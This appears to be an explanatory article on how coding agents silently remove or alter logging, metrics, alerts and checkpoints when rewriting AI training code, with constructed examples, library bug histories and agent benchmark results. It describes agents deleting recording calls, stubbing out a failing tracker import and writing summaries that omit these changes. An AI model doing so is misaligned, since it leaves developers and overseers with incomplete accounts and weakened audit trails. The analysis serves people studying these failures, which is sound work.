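# How language models remove or change logging and monitoring code when they rewrite software

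## What training code records, and what counts as a silent change

Coding agents are language models that read, edit and run the code in a software repository over many steps. Developers use them to write new programs and to rewrite old ones, for example to tidy the structure, move to a newer library, translate the code into another language or make it faster. Some of these programs train AI models. A training program produces a model and also records how its error fell, its scores on new data and the settings used. A rewrite can damage these records without affecting the model. The program still runs and passes its tests, but a metric is missing or now measures something else.

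According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), puts the AI-generated share of new code at his company at 75%, up from 50% the autumn before. Anthropic counts lines merged to production, while Google counts code that a model generated and an engineer approved. Both figures are self-reported, and neither separates training code from the rest.

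A *recording call* is any call a program makes to write down what it did, whether as a log line, a metric, a saved configuration, an evaluation result, a checkpoint or an alert. Together, these records form an audit trail that lets someone who did not watch the run establish what the program did, on what data and with what result.

### The training loop

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the model's answers are far from the right ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. A routine called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust each parameter slightly to lower the loss, and the program repeats these steps with the next batch. One execution of the whole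 program is a training run.

Large batches give steadier gradients, but they may not fit in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Gradient accumulation is the usual way round this. The program cuts the batch into micro-batches, computes the gradient of each in turn, adds the gradients up, and lets the optimiser act only once the whole batch has gone through. With four micro-batches whose losses are L₁ to L₄, the optimiser receives

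g = ¼ (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + ∇L₃ + ∇L₄)

This equals the gradient for a single batch four times the size, provided that the micro-batches are the same size and the model processes each example independently of the others in the batch. The loop counts both micro-batches and updates, so a record labelled "step 100" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which of the two the program calls a step.

The loop below is a constructed example in the style of PyTorch, a Python library for training models. It processes 1,000 micro-batches and accumulates gradients over every 4, so the optimiser makes 250 updates. It contains six recording calls.

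```python
save_config(config)                                    # configuration
for i, (x, y) in enumerate(micro_batches, start=1):    # i = 1 ... 1000
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
    if torch.isnan(loss):
        alert(f"loss is not a number at micro-batch {i}")     # alert
    (loss / 4).backward()              # add this gradient to the sum
    if i % 10 == 0:
        track("train/loss", loss.item(), step=i)              # loss
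        track("train/grad_norm", grad_norm(model), step=i)    # gradient norm
    if i % 4 == 0:
        optimizer.step()               # update the parameters
        optimizer.zero_grad()          # empty the sum
    if i % 250 == 0:
        track("val/loss", evaluate(model, val_data), step=i)  # evaluation
    if i % 500 == 0:
        save_checkpoint(model, optimizer, step=i)             # checkpoint
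```

| Recording call | When | Records in a healthy run | Question it lets someone answer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | once, at the start | 1 | With what settings, data and random seed did the run begin? |
| Loss | every 10 micro-batches | 100 | Was the model learning, and where did it stall or jump? |
| Gradient norm | every 10 micro-batches | 100 | Was training stable, and when did it stop being so? |
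| Evaluation | every 250 micro-batches | 4 | How well did the model do on data outside its training set? |
| Checkpoint | every 500 micro-batches | 2 | What exactly was the model at this point? |
| Alert | if the loss is not a number | 0 | Did the arithmetic break down, and where? |

What these records mean depends on small details of the code. The program divides the loss by 4 before computing the gradient but records the undivided value, so the curve shows the true loss per micro-batch. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Because 10 is not a multiple of 4, half of the recorded norms (at micro-batches 10, 30, 50 and so on) are computed from gradients summed over only two micro-batches, and the other half from gradients summed over the full four. Anyone who sees the gradient norm curve without reading the code may mistake the resulting zigzag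 for instability.

The evaluation call is an evaluation hook, code attached to the training loop that tests the model at set intervals and records the result. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters. Here it also includes the optimiser's state, so that training can resume from it. Someone can use the checkpoints at 500 and 1,000 to recompute the evaluations made at those points, but the scores at 250 and 750 exist only in the record.

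### How machine-learning projects log

Research on recording calls has mostly counted logging statements, the calls that write a text message, usually with a severity level such as INFO or ERROR. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Khomh and Li, 2023) examined 110 open-source projects on GitHub. These were selected from 1,547 projects that import a machine-learning library, using filters on the number of commits, stars and authors, largely to exclude tutorials and coursework. Of the 110, 86 contained at least one logging statement, and the average density was one statement per 290 lines of code. The paper compared this with earlier studies of other software, which had found higher densities in C and C++ (one per 30 lines), Java (one per 51) and C# (one per 58), and a lower density only in Android applications (one per 479).

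The figure of one logging statement per 290 lines varies between studies. *An Empirical Study of Logging Practice in CUDA-based Deep Learning Systems* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found 7,561 statements in 1,466,769 lines across 33 projects, or one per 194 lines, though it sampled only from projects where a search for logging keywords had succeeded. The 110-project study later grew to 502 projects and 86,143 statements, and *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives its density as about one per 1,150 lines. The three densities differ by a factor of almost six, but all are far lower than those for C, C++ and Java. A deleted statement in machine-learning code therefore seems to have fewer nearby statements that could replace it, although none of these studies tested that.

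Machine-learning projects record information with two kinds of tool. General-purpose libraries, such as Python's built-in `logging` module, send lines of text to a screen or a file. Experiment trackers, such as MLflow, TensorBoard and Weights & Biases, store each run's settings, metrics and files so that people can chart and compare them. In the 110 projects, general-purpose statements outnumbered machine-learning-specific ones 11 to 1, and developers often used them for work that a tracker would do better. In one example that Foalem and colleagues reproduce, a single `logger.info` message records the epoch (the number of the current pass through the data), the loss and the accuracy. Chen and colleagues found both kinds of library in 64% of the projects they studied. Rewriting such code is awkward because a line that looks like a progress message may be the only record of a metric.

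Model training contains more logging statements than any other stage. In the 2023 study, two researchers sorted about 2,000 statements by hand and placed 35.83% in model training, 15.84% in data processing, 14.47% in data loading, 6.20% in evaluation and 3.66% in deployment, with another 19.51% in code outside any machine-learning component. Chen and colleagues found a similar share in training, 37.2%. Tracker calls are concentrated there, since training accounted for 50.2% of the deep-learning-specific statements they sampled and 25.4% of the general-purpose ones. Real projects also record much that is missing from the six-call example. Foalem and colleagues list elapsed time, memory use and model size during training, corrupted files and missing values during data preparation, and the versions of the libraries and the number of GPUs in the environment.

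These counts do not include every recording call. The 2023 study searched for calls with names such as `log`, `info`, `warn` and `error`, so it would miss a call with another name that writes a checkpoint or a configuration file. The studies also describe code as it stood in the repository and did not track what happened to a statement when someone rewrote the surrounding code.

### Code transformations and what they preserve

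A code transformation is a rewrite of existing code. A refactoring changes a program's structure without changing what it does. A framework migration moves the program to another library, for instance by replacing a hand-written training loop with one the library supplies. A port rewrites the program in another programming language, and an optimisation makes it run faster or use less memory. Pichai says that agents and engineers working together completed a complex migration at Google six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier.

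Anthropic regularly tests its new models by having them optimise training code. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, though Anthropic warns that this figure depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. If the starting code contained a recording call that took time and that no check read, deleting it could only help the score. This is an inference from the test's design; the published results give speedups but don't count recording calls before and after.

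A change is behaviour-preserving if the program gives the same outputs as before for the same inputs. For training code, the difficulty is deciding what counts as an output. Suppose a run of the old program produces final parameters θ and records R, and a run of the rewritten program produces θ′ and R′. A developer who asks for a faster loop usually expects θ′ ≈ θ. The match is approximate because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The rewrite preserves the records only if R′ also matches R, apart from timestamps and timings.

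A rewrite can easily preserve the parameters without preserving the records. Deleting the gradient-norm call from the example leaves θ′ exactly equal to θ, because the call only reads the gradient, but it removes 100 of the run's 207 records. Deleting the alert is harder to notice, since in a successful run it changes neither the parameters nor the records. The difference appears only on an input that makes the loss break down, so a claim that a rewrite preserves the records has to hold for failing runs as well as successful ones.

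### Three tests for a silent change

A silent change is a change to a recording call, or to what the call records, that meets three tests:

1. Nobody asked for it.
2. It raises no error and makes no test fail.
3. The summary that the agent writes of its work contains no mention of it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the example loop faster. The agent speeds up the data loading and also deletes the gradient-norm call, because computing the norm and copying it off the GPU take time. The repository's tests check that the loss falls over a short run, and they pass. The agent summarizes its work as "Faster data loading, same training results". The deletion meets all three criteria for a silent change.

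The same edit would be a requested change if the developer's instruction had included "and drop the gradient norm, nobody looks at it". Suppose instead that the agent removes the call that saves the configuration, but the repository has a test that runs the loop briefly and then opens the configuration file. The test fails, and the developer learns of the removal within minutes. The agent could also space the evaluations 500 micro-batches apart, which nobody requested and no test detects, but write in its summary that the run now has two evaluations instead of four. A developer who dislikes that decision can then reverse it.

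A developer who writes "clean up the logging" probably still wants the loss curve recorded. It is sensible to treat a request as covering only the changes a reader would expect from it. Similarly, a summary should count as mentioning a change only if a reader could tell which record the agent touched, so "removed redundant code" is too vague. The same deletion can be silent in one project and break a test in another, but tests seldom check log output, so most such deletions are probably silent.

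The baseline is always the code before the rewrite, even if that code recorded things badly. Foalem and colleagues labelled 2,448 flawed pieces of logging code in 444 machine-learning repositories and sorted the flaws into 12 types, such as Missing Hyperparameter Logging and Metric Overwrite. An agent makes a silent change if it repairs one of these flaws without saying so, but not if it carries the flaw over unchanged.

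Deleting logging code is not wrong in itself. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a distinct maintenance activity and collects 387 cases from real projects, with 11 reasons for removal. Coding agents that attempted these cases usually produced valid output, but their choices had only limited agreement with the developers' changes. "Silent" describes how a change reaches the developer and does not imply intent or harm. For example, an agent that deletes a duplicate of the line that logs the loss, without mentioning it, has made a silent change that is probably an improvement.

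## How a rewrite drops a recording call or changes what it records

A coding agent can change a file by making a targeted edit, which replaces only one passage, or by writing out a new version of the whole file. A targeted edit removes a recording call only if the call is in the passage the model chose to replace. When the model writes out the whole file, it has to reproduce every call that should stay, and it can leave one out without deciding to remove it.

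### Code that the model writes out again

The example training loop makes 207 records in a healthy run. Suppose it is in a 900-line file and a developer asks for faster data loading. The agent rewrites the whole file. The new version loads data faster but lacks the line `save_config(config)`, so the run trains the same model but makes only 206 records. A model can also keep every line but change one slightly, such as by writing `i % 500` in the evaluation hook where the old file had `i % 250`.

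Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much content models lose or alter when they rewrite documents. They gave 19 models files from 52 professional fields and asked for a change followed by its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it back, so a perfect model would end with the original file. After ten of these round trips, the models had lost or altered half of the content on average, and the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) about a quarter. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, as with the changed evaluation interval. About 80% of the damage came from a small number of round trips in which the share of intact content fell by at least 10 percentage points, so a model could handle a file perfectly several times before damaging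 it.

Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models showing no loss on Python files by the paper's measure, so the average figures are a poor guide to training code. But the paper calls a model ready for a field if it scores 98%, which may leave room for one missing line. The files in the main test were also short, at a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. It is unclear whether scores also drop this way on long Python files.

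In tests by Laban and colleagues, four GPT models did slightly worse with tools than without them. Editing tools should reduce the problem, since they let an agent change three lines without touching the other 897, but the models wrote files out themselves more often than they ran code to make an exact change. The paper describes its tools as basic, and a commercial coding agent may do better.

Moving code makes the model write it out again even when every other edit is targeted, because the agent deletes the passage in one file and has to produce it in another. This caused an outage in 2025 at Sketch, a company that makes a coding agent. As the security researcher Schneier recounts in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), a language model was refactoring and moved a block of code between files. On the way it turned a `break`, which ends a loop, into a `continue`, which starts the loop's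 next pass. The line stood beside an error log. The constructed code below has the same shape:

```python
while True:
    try:
        batch = read_batch(source)
    except ReadError as err:
        log.error(f"cannot read {source}: {err}")
        break              # after the move: continue
    process(batch)
```

When the program cannot read a source, `break` ends the loop after one error message, while `continue` makes the program retry, fail and log the same message forever. In the real case, this endless loop crashed the system. Schneier classes it as a failure of processing integrity.

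In the constructed example, moving the code left the logging statement unchanged, but the same failure can now produce one message or a million. A reviewer who checked only that the log calls were still there would have approved the edit. According to comments under Schneier's post, the team had relied on manual review, and the tool's developer responded by letting the agent copy and paste. This addresses the cause, because copying preserves the text exactly and the model no longer has to reproduce it.

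### Calls that look like clutter

Most lines in a program compute a value that a later line uses. A call such as `track(...)` returns nothing the program needs and is there for its side effect, a change outside the calculation such as a new entry in a file. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, deletes calculations whose results go unused, but only after establishing that they have no side effects. A language model relies on the text it is given, and if that text does not include the definition of `track`, the call can look like code a developer forgot to delete.

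In a hypothetical example, a developer asks an agent to simplify a training loop, and the agent deletes the call that records the gradient norm. No other line uses the function `grad_norm`, so the agent deletes that too, along with an import that only `grad_norm` needed. Both later deletions are correct, because the code has become unused, but anyone who wants the metric back must now rewrite the function as well as the call.

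The alert is at risk for a different reason: an agent asked to make the code faster has a good argument for deleting it. At each of the 1,000 micro-batches, the CPU has to wait for the GPU to finish computing the loss before it can decide whether to send the alert. Removing the check saves a meaningful amount of time, and a healthy run looks the same without it.

Human developers, too, remove logging most often while tidying code. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* reports on 735 removals, verified by hand, in 164 Python and Java repositories. Simplification or refactoring accounted for 227 of them (31%), changed product requirements for 128 and redesigned error handling for 90. Only 29 were meant to save time or storage. In 279 cases, developers deleted only logging statements. In the rest, they removed the logging along with other code, replaced it or moved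 it. The right-hand column of the table below gives invented examples of how each pattern might look in the training loop.

| What happened to the logging code | Cases | A similar edit to the training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Logging statements went alone | 279 | The gradient-norm line goes |
| It went with a branch or loop | 21 | The whole `isnan` block goes, alert included |
| It went with an error handler | 45 | A handler that noted unreadable data files goes |
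| It went with a method, class or large block | 69 | An old `evaluate` function goes, with the log lines inside it |
| It went with a feature, parameter or data path | 58 | The validation data goes, and the evaluation hook with it |
| The logger's imports or setup went | 49 | The line that connects the program to its tracker goes |
| An exception took its place | 46 | The run stops with an error and sends no alert |
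| Other output took its place | 13 | `print` replaces `track` |
| It moved elsewhere | 6 | A shared helper function records the loss |
| Several of these at once | 149 | The validation data goes, and `print` replaces `track` |

These changes, which projects accepted, show how logging gets removed in ordinary maintenance. They concern text loggers, not experiment trackers. Coding agents that attempted some of the same tasks often deleted logging that the developers had kept. Instructing agents to look after the logging may not help much. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* that agents failed to comply with 67% of constructive requests about logging.

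### Hooks with no counterpart in the new code

A framework trainer is a ready-made training loop that runs on the model, data and settings the developer supplies. The Trainer in Transformers, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, is widely used. Developers attach their own code to it through callbacks, functions that the trainer runs at fixed moments, such as the end of an evaluation.

An agent that moves the example loop to this trainer has to find a new place for six recording calls. The trainer has settings for recording the loss, running evaluations and saving checkpoints, but none for the alert, so someone must write a callback. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* documentation page describes callbacks as "read only", meaning they can inspect the training loop but influence it only through a small control object, for example to stop the run. If the old hook did more, such as skipping a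 batch whose loss was not a number, the developer has to modify the trainer itself. An agent that converts only the calls with an obvious equivalent delivers a working program without the alert. This example is constructed, but the two designs do differ in this way.

The trainer's default settings can remove far more. The setting `report_to` lists the trackers that receive the metrics, and it defaults to "none". In a constructed migration of the example loop that leaves this default in place, 204 records (100 losses, 100 gradient norms and four evaluation results) never reach the tracker, although the program can still print them to the screen. Adding Weights & Biases to `report_to` restores the metrics, but the model files don't reach the tracker unless the developer also changes `WANDB_LOG_MODEL`, which is "false" by default.

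Earlier versions of Transformers looked for installed trackers and used any they found. The *Transformers v5 release notes* list the new default, which no longer does this, among the breaking changes. A program that relied on the old behaviour can lose its tracker after the upgrade, even if its own code stays the same. This change was deliberate and announced, but a developer who asks a coding agent to update the project's libraries may not notice it if the agent's summary omits the new default and no test reads the tracker.

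Version 5 also replaces `logging_dir`, the setting for the folder where TensorBoard's records go, with an environment variable, a value set outside the program. An agent that runs into an error over the old setting could delete it without setting the variable (a constructed case, like the migration). The records would then go to the default folder, and a dashboard that reads the old folder would show nothing new.

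An agent can also remove a hook while matching code to another implementation. In another constructed case, a developer finds a faster public implementation of the same training method, which has no evaluation hook, and asks the agent to make the project's loop match it. If the agent treats every difference between the two files as something to remove, it removes the hook too, and the run makes 203 records. A test that compares the final parameters from before and after the rewrite still passes, since evaluation normally reads the model without changing it.

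### An import that fails

Coding agents often run programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that may lack some of the packages on the developer's own machine. An experiment tracker may be among the missing ones, since it often needs an account and a network connection. The program then stops at the line that imports the tracker. In this constructed example, the agent gets past the error with a stub, a function that has the right name and does nothing:

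```python
try:
    from tracker import track
except ImportError:
    def track(*args, **kwargs):
        pass
```

The program now runs in the sandbox and the tests pass. It behaves as before on machines that have the tracker. Without the tracker, the old program would have stopped within a second, and somebody would have installed the package, but the new one trains to the end and saves only three of its 207 records (the configuration and two checkpoints). A cruder repair deletes the import and keeps only the empty function, so no machine records any metrics.

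Programmers use the same `try` and `except` pattern for packages that really are optional, so it does not look suspicious. Some libraries also fail silently by design. One Hugging Face callback reports progress to the job-management system Kubeflow, and its documentation lists silent failure as a feature, so that a network problem cannot interrupt training. This is reasonable for a run that costs thousands of dollars a day, but the program runs the same way whether or not its reports arrive.

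### A new name or a new step counter

A rewrite can keep a recording call but change the record it leaves, most simply by renaming a metric. Suppose an agent renames `val/loss` to `eval_loss` to match a framework's style. The values are the same, but the tracker now shows an old curve that has stopped and a new one that has just started. An alert that warns the team when `val/loss` goes above 3.5 will never fire again, because no new values arrive under that name.

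A metric's name can affect training itself. Hugging Face's early-stopping callback ends a run when a chosen metric, which it looks up by name, has worsened for a set number of evaluations. An agent that names the wrong metric changes when the run ends and possibly which version of the model the run keeps.

A changed step counter does more damage to the record. The example loop counts its 1,000 micro-batches, but many trainers count updates, and this run has 250 of those. In a constructed rewrite, the agent moves the recording calls into the block that updates the parameters, replaces `i` with a count of updates and keeps the intervals of 10, 250 and 500. The run then makes 25 loss records instead of 100, 25 gradient norms instead of 100, one evaluation instead of four and no checkpoints. Including the configuration, the total is 52 records. Somebody will soon notice that the checkpoints are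 missing, because the run ends without a saved model. The missing loss records and evaluations are easier to overlook.

If the agent also adjusts the intervals, the number of records stays about the same, but the last one is labeled 250 instead of 1,000. On a chart next to an older run, the model seems to learn four times as fast.

Experienced users also get confused about what a trainer counts as a step. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Trainer doesn't show the loss at each step*, a user had set 16 accumulation steps and asked for a record every 100 steps, but nothing appeared at iteration 100. This suggests the trainer was counting updates, in which case the first record was due only after 1,600 micro-batches.

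### One process out of many

Large training runs divide each batch among several processes, usually one per GPU. Each process computes the loss on its own share of the data, and the program averages the gradients before it updates the parameters. To record the loss correctly, the program also has to average the loss across processes and log the result once.

In a hypothetical training run, four processes have losses of 2.4, 2.7, 2.9 and 3.2 at one step. The old code computes and records the average, 2.8. The agent finds the exchange between the processes slow and changes the code so that the first process records only its own loss, and the tracker receives 2.4. If the program distributes the data at random, the curve only becomes noisier. If each process reads from a different source, and the first reads code while another reads news, the curve tracks the model's progress on code alone but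 is still named `train/loss`.

If only the first process checks for a loss that is not a number (NaN), it can't detect one in the third process until the invalid value has spread through the averaged gradients into the parameters. The alert therefore fires after the next update and names the wrong micro-batch.

Lightrun's *Incorrect loss values calculated for TPU training*, a copy of a bug report about Transformers, documents a closely related fault in experiment-tracking code that people wrote without a language model. A user was training on TPUs, Google's chips for AI, and each process computed the loss on a separate part of the data. The run therefore produced one loss value per process, none of them the loss on the whole dataset, and the values in Weights & Biases were wrong. Recording from a single process is normal practice, and the Kubeflow callback does it too, but this code failed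 to average the losses first.

### Evaluation with dropout left on

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the model's internal values to zero on each pass, so that the model does not depend on a few of them. It should be off during evaluation. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` turns it off and `model.train()` turns it back on. `torch.no_grad()` saves memory during evaluation by not storing the information used to compute gradients, but it does not affect dropout.

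`torch.no_grad()` and `model.eval()` are easy to confuse, since both seem to mean "we are not training now". In a constructed example, an agent speeds up the function `evaluate` by adding `torch.no_grad()` and removes `model.eval()` as a duplicate. The run still makes four evaluation records with the usual names and step numbers. But each one now records the loss with dropout still on, which is usually too high, and evaluating the same checkpoint again gives a different number. The trained model also changes slightly, because evaluation now draws from the same sequence of random numbers as training.

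Forgetting `model.train()` afterwards is worse for the model. Dropout then stays off after the first evaluation, so the last three quarters of the example run train without it. The recorded training loss is likely to drop at that point, which could be mistaken for progress.

### A loss of 2.8 that appears as 0.7

The example loop divides the loss by 4 for the gradient but records the undivided value. An agent might tidy these lines as follows:

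```python
# before
(loss / 4).backward()
if i % 10 == 0:
    track("train/loss", loss.item(), step=i)

# after
loss = loss / 4
loss.backward()
if i % 10 == 0:
    track("train/loss", loss.item(), step=i)
```

The recording call is identical in both versions, and so are the gradients and the trained model. But by the time the rewritten program records `loss`, the variable holds a quarter of the original value, so a loss of 2.8 appears in the tracker as 0.7. The shape of the loss curve doesn't change. For a language model, a loss of 2.8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens (e^2.8 ≈ 16.4), while 0.7 corresponds to two (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0).

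The edit is an invented example, but real libraries have produced the same result. In Lightrun's copy of a 2021 bug report, *Trainer reported loss is wrong when using DeepSpeed and gradient_accumulation_steps > 1*, a user compared runs with one and eight accumulation steps and saw vastly different losses on the screen. The losses differed because DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, divided the loss by the number of steps before returning it. One of the developers concluded that nothing needed fixing if Hugging Face was content with the divided value.

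A more recent case comes from mmathew23, a contributor to the fine-tuning library Unsloth. With Transformers 4.57, the trainer divided the loss of some models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, after Unsloth had already divided it. Removing the extra division made the training loss consistent with the evaluation loss again.

Some projects correct for the division in their own code. A project at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, multiplies the losses by the number of accumulation steps before logging them, and a comment explains why. Without the comment, the multiplication would look like a mistake, and if an agent removed it, the logged losses in every later run would be too low by that factor.

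### Two averages of the same losses

Texts differ in length, so micro-batches can contain different numbers of tokens. Suppose that one micro-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 per token, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

- Unweighted: (2.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.5
- By token: (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 2.9

The unweighted average treats the micro-batches as equals. The average by token gives the same answer as a single large batch of 1,000 tokens would. With G micro-batches, where nᵢ is the number of tokens in micro-batch i and Lᵢ its average loss, the gap between the two is

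(Σ nᵢLᵢ / Σ nᵢ) − (Σ Lᵢ / G) = Cov(n, L) / n̄

Here n̄ is the average number of tokens per micro-batch, and Cov(n, L) is the covariance between token count and loss, which is positive when longer micro-batches tend to have higher losses. In the example, the covariance is 200 and n̄ is 500, so the gap is 0.4. If all the micro-batches have the same number of tokens, the covariance is zero and the two rules give the same result.

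If the program also trains on the unweighted average, the choice of average affects the model. Each token in the short micro-batch then has a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/1,800, so each token in the short one counts nine times as much in the gradient. Averaging by token gives every token a weight of 1/1,000.

An agent can switch between the rules with a small edit. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a custom loss function should accept the total number of tokens so that the loss is averaged by token. Otherwise, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps. By that description, an agent that rewrites the function and leaves out the token count would change the reported loss from 2.9 to 2.5 under the same metric name. This edit is a made-up example, but people made the same error in widely used training libraries, where it survived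 for years.

### The gradient-accumulation bug of 2024

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (October 2024) reported that common training libraries gave different results with gradient accumulation than with one large batch, although the two are supposed to match. Benjamin Marie had noticed the week before that losses were higher with accumulation than without it. Unsloth repeated the comparison with 16 texts per update, processed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 at a time, and found that the recorded loss rose with the number of accumulation steps.

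Unsloth tested whether the loss calculation was the cause by removing the division by the number of tokens. The curves for all the settings then coincided, which pointed to the division rather than to rounding error, a popular explanation because a computer rounds a little each time it adds two numbers. The libraries had computed an average for each micro-batch and then averaged the averages, giving 2.5 where 2.9 was correct. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published the next day, gives the correct rule, which is to add up the loss over all the micro-batches and divide by the total number of tokens, leaving out padding (the filler that makes texts equally long).

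Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty method always overstates the loss. The proof rests on the assumption that every text has the same total loss whatever its length, so short texts must have a higher loss per token. That pattern may well be typical, because a model has more context later in a long text. But it depends on the data, and in the example with 100 and 900 tokens the faulty average is too low.

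The fault changed the trained models as well as the records. Unsloth fine-tuned a small set of added parameters with and without accumulation and measured the distance between the results. Rounding alone accounted for a distance of 0.0068. With the faulty average, the distance was 0.0196 to 0.0286 and grew with the number of accumulation steps. In its post, Unsloth does not say whether the resulting models were noticeably worse at anything.

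By then the fault was at least three years old. Unsloth credits a researcher, Zhaofeng, with finding it in 2021. Before the fix, another user described it precisely in a GitHub issue, *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used*. The first token of a text has nothing to predict it from, so a text of 11 tokens has 10 to predict and a text of 101 has 100. Each predicted token in the shorter text produced a gradient ten times as large as one in the longer text.

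The maintainers agreed with the description but replied that changing all the models would break too much existing code. One of them pointed out that the project already had automatic tests that checked whether training with and without accumulation gave the same results. Such a test passes whenever its texts are all the same length, which may be why it had never failed. Another user reported that accumulation gave much worse results than a large batch. The discussion then stopped, and an automatic rule marked the issue as stale.

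Hugging Face had a fix within 24 hours of Unsloth's post and acknowledged that the issue had been in Transformers "for some time". muellerzr (2024), writing as a member of the Transformers team in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, says that most training frameworks had the same problem. A wrong average is hard to notice in a single run because the curve still starts high, falls and levels off as it should, and someone who sees a value of 2.5 can't tell that it should be 2.9. The users who found the fault had all compared two settings that should have given the same result.

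The fix had gaps. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 reports a much larger loss with accumulation than without. A later GitHub issue, for a development version of Transformers 5.13, concerns label smoothing, which trains a model to give slightly less certain answers. The 2024 change had supplied the token count to the main loss calculation but not to the separate file that handles label smoothing. With eight accumulation steps, the first three recorded gradient norms were 2.95, 3.01 and 2.60, compared with 0.33, 0.32 and 0.30 for the same data in a single batch. The user who reported this had a correction ready, and warned that it would change the recorded loss and gradient norms by a factor of roughly the number of accumulation steps for anyone who uses label smoothing with gradient accumulation.

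## What has been measured about coding agents and logging code

The examples above show how a rewrite can damage a run's records, but nobody seems to have measured how often coding agents cause such damage by removing or changing calls to experiment trackers. Two studies from 2026 cover ordinary logging statements. In one, agents were told to remove logging from real source files. The other compared the logging in code that agents and people contributed to open-source projects. Neither measured how often agents delete logging that nobody mentioned, but they give some idea of how well agents judge what to delete and how they respond to instructions.

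### How often developers remove logging

*Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* began with changes that developers made to popular Python and Java repositories in the five years up to June 2026. It found 14,931 file changes that touched logging code. Developers modified existing logging in 9,556 of these, added logging in 3,427, removed it in 1,564 and moved it in 384. A program sorted the changes into these categories, and by its count 10.5% were removals. When the researchers read the 1,564 removals, they confirmed only the 735 described earlier, so the true share could be closer to 5%.

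The 30.9% of confirmed removals that came with simplification or refactoring is the nearest thing to a human baseline for rewrites. These 227 removals could have come from 1,000 refactorings or from 100,000, because the study did not count the refactorings that left logging unchanged. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often refactoring removes logging.

### The 387 removal tasks

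For the LogRem dataset, the researchers chose 387 of the 735 removals in which they could separate the logging change from the rest of the edit. Of these, 279 delete only logging statements, 49 delete imports or setup, and 59 are replacements.

For each task, an agent received the source file as it was before the developers' change and a short description of the change's purpose. The description indicated that at least some logging code should be removed, but not which code or how much. One such change comes from vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers noticed that it logged users' complete requests even when request logging was off, and they deleted the two statements responsible.

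The scoring compares D, the set of logging code that the developers removed, with A, the set that the agent removed:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the agent's removals that the developers also made, \|A ∩ D\| / \|A\| |
| Recall | Share of the developers' removals that the agent also made, \|A ∩ D\| / \|D\| |
| Over-removal | A contains logging code that the developers kept |
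| Under-removal | D contains logging code that the agent kept |
| Preservation of unrelated code | The agent made no edits outside the logging code |
| Alignment | The output is valid, A = D, and the agent preserved unrelated code |

Suppose a file has ten logging statements and the developers removed four of them. An agent removes five, including three of those four. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4, with two cases of over-removal and one of under-removal. If it had removed exactly the same four as the developers but also renamed a variable elsewhere, it would have perfect precision and recall but still fail the alignment test.

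Validity is a much weaker requirement. The agent has to return the revised file in a form that a syntax checker can parse, but the program does not have to run.

### What the agents removed

The study tested eight combinations of agent and model. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are commercial agents, while OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are open source and work with models from different companies. Three of the five models are "Flash" versions, a label for fast, cheap models, so stronger models might do better. All figures in the table are percentages, and the over-removal and under-removal columns give the share of tasks in which each happened at least once.

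| Agent and model | Aligned | Precision | Recall | Over-removal | Under-removal | Unrelated code preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.3 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1 | 49.2 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 41.1 | 42.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18.1 | 54.5 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 42.6 | 45.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.3 | 55.0 | 65.6 | 50.4 | 39.3 | 45.7 |
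| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 16.8 | 54.5 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.4 | 51.2 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 19.6 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| OpenHands, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 15.2 | 52.7 | 61.4 | 57.6 | 45.0 | 45.2 |

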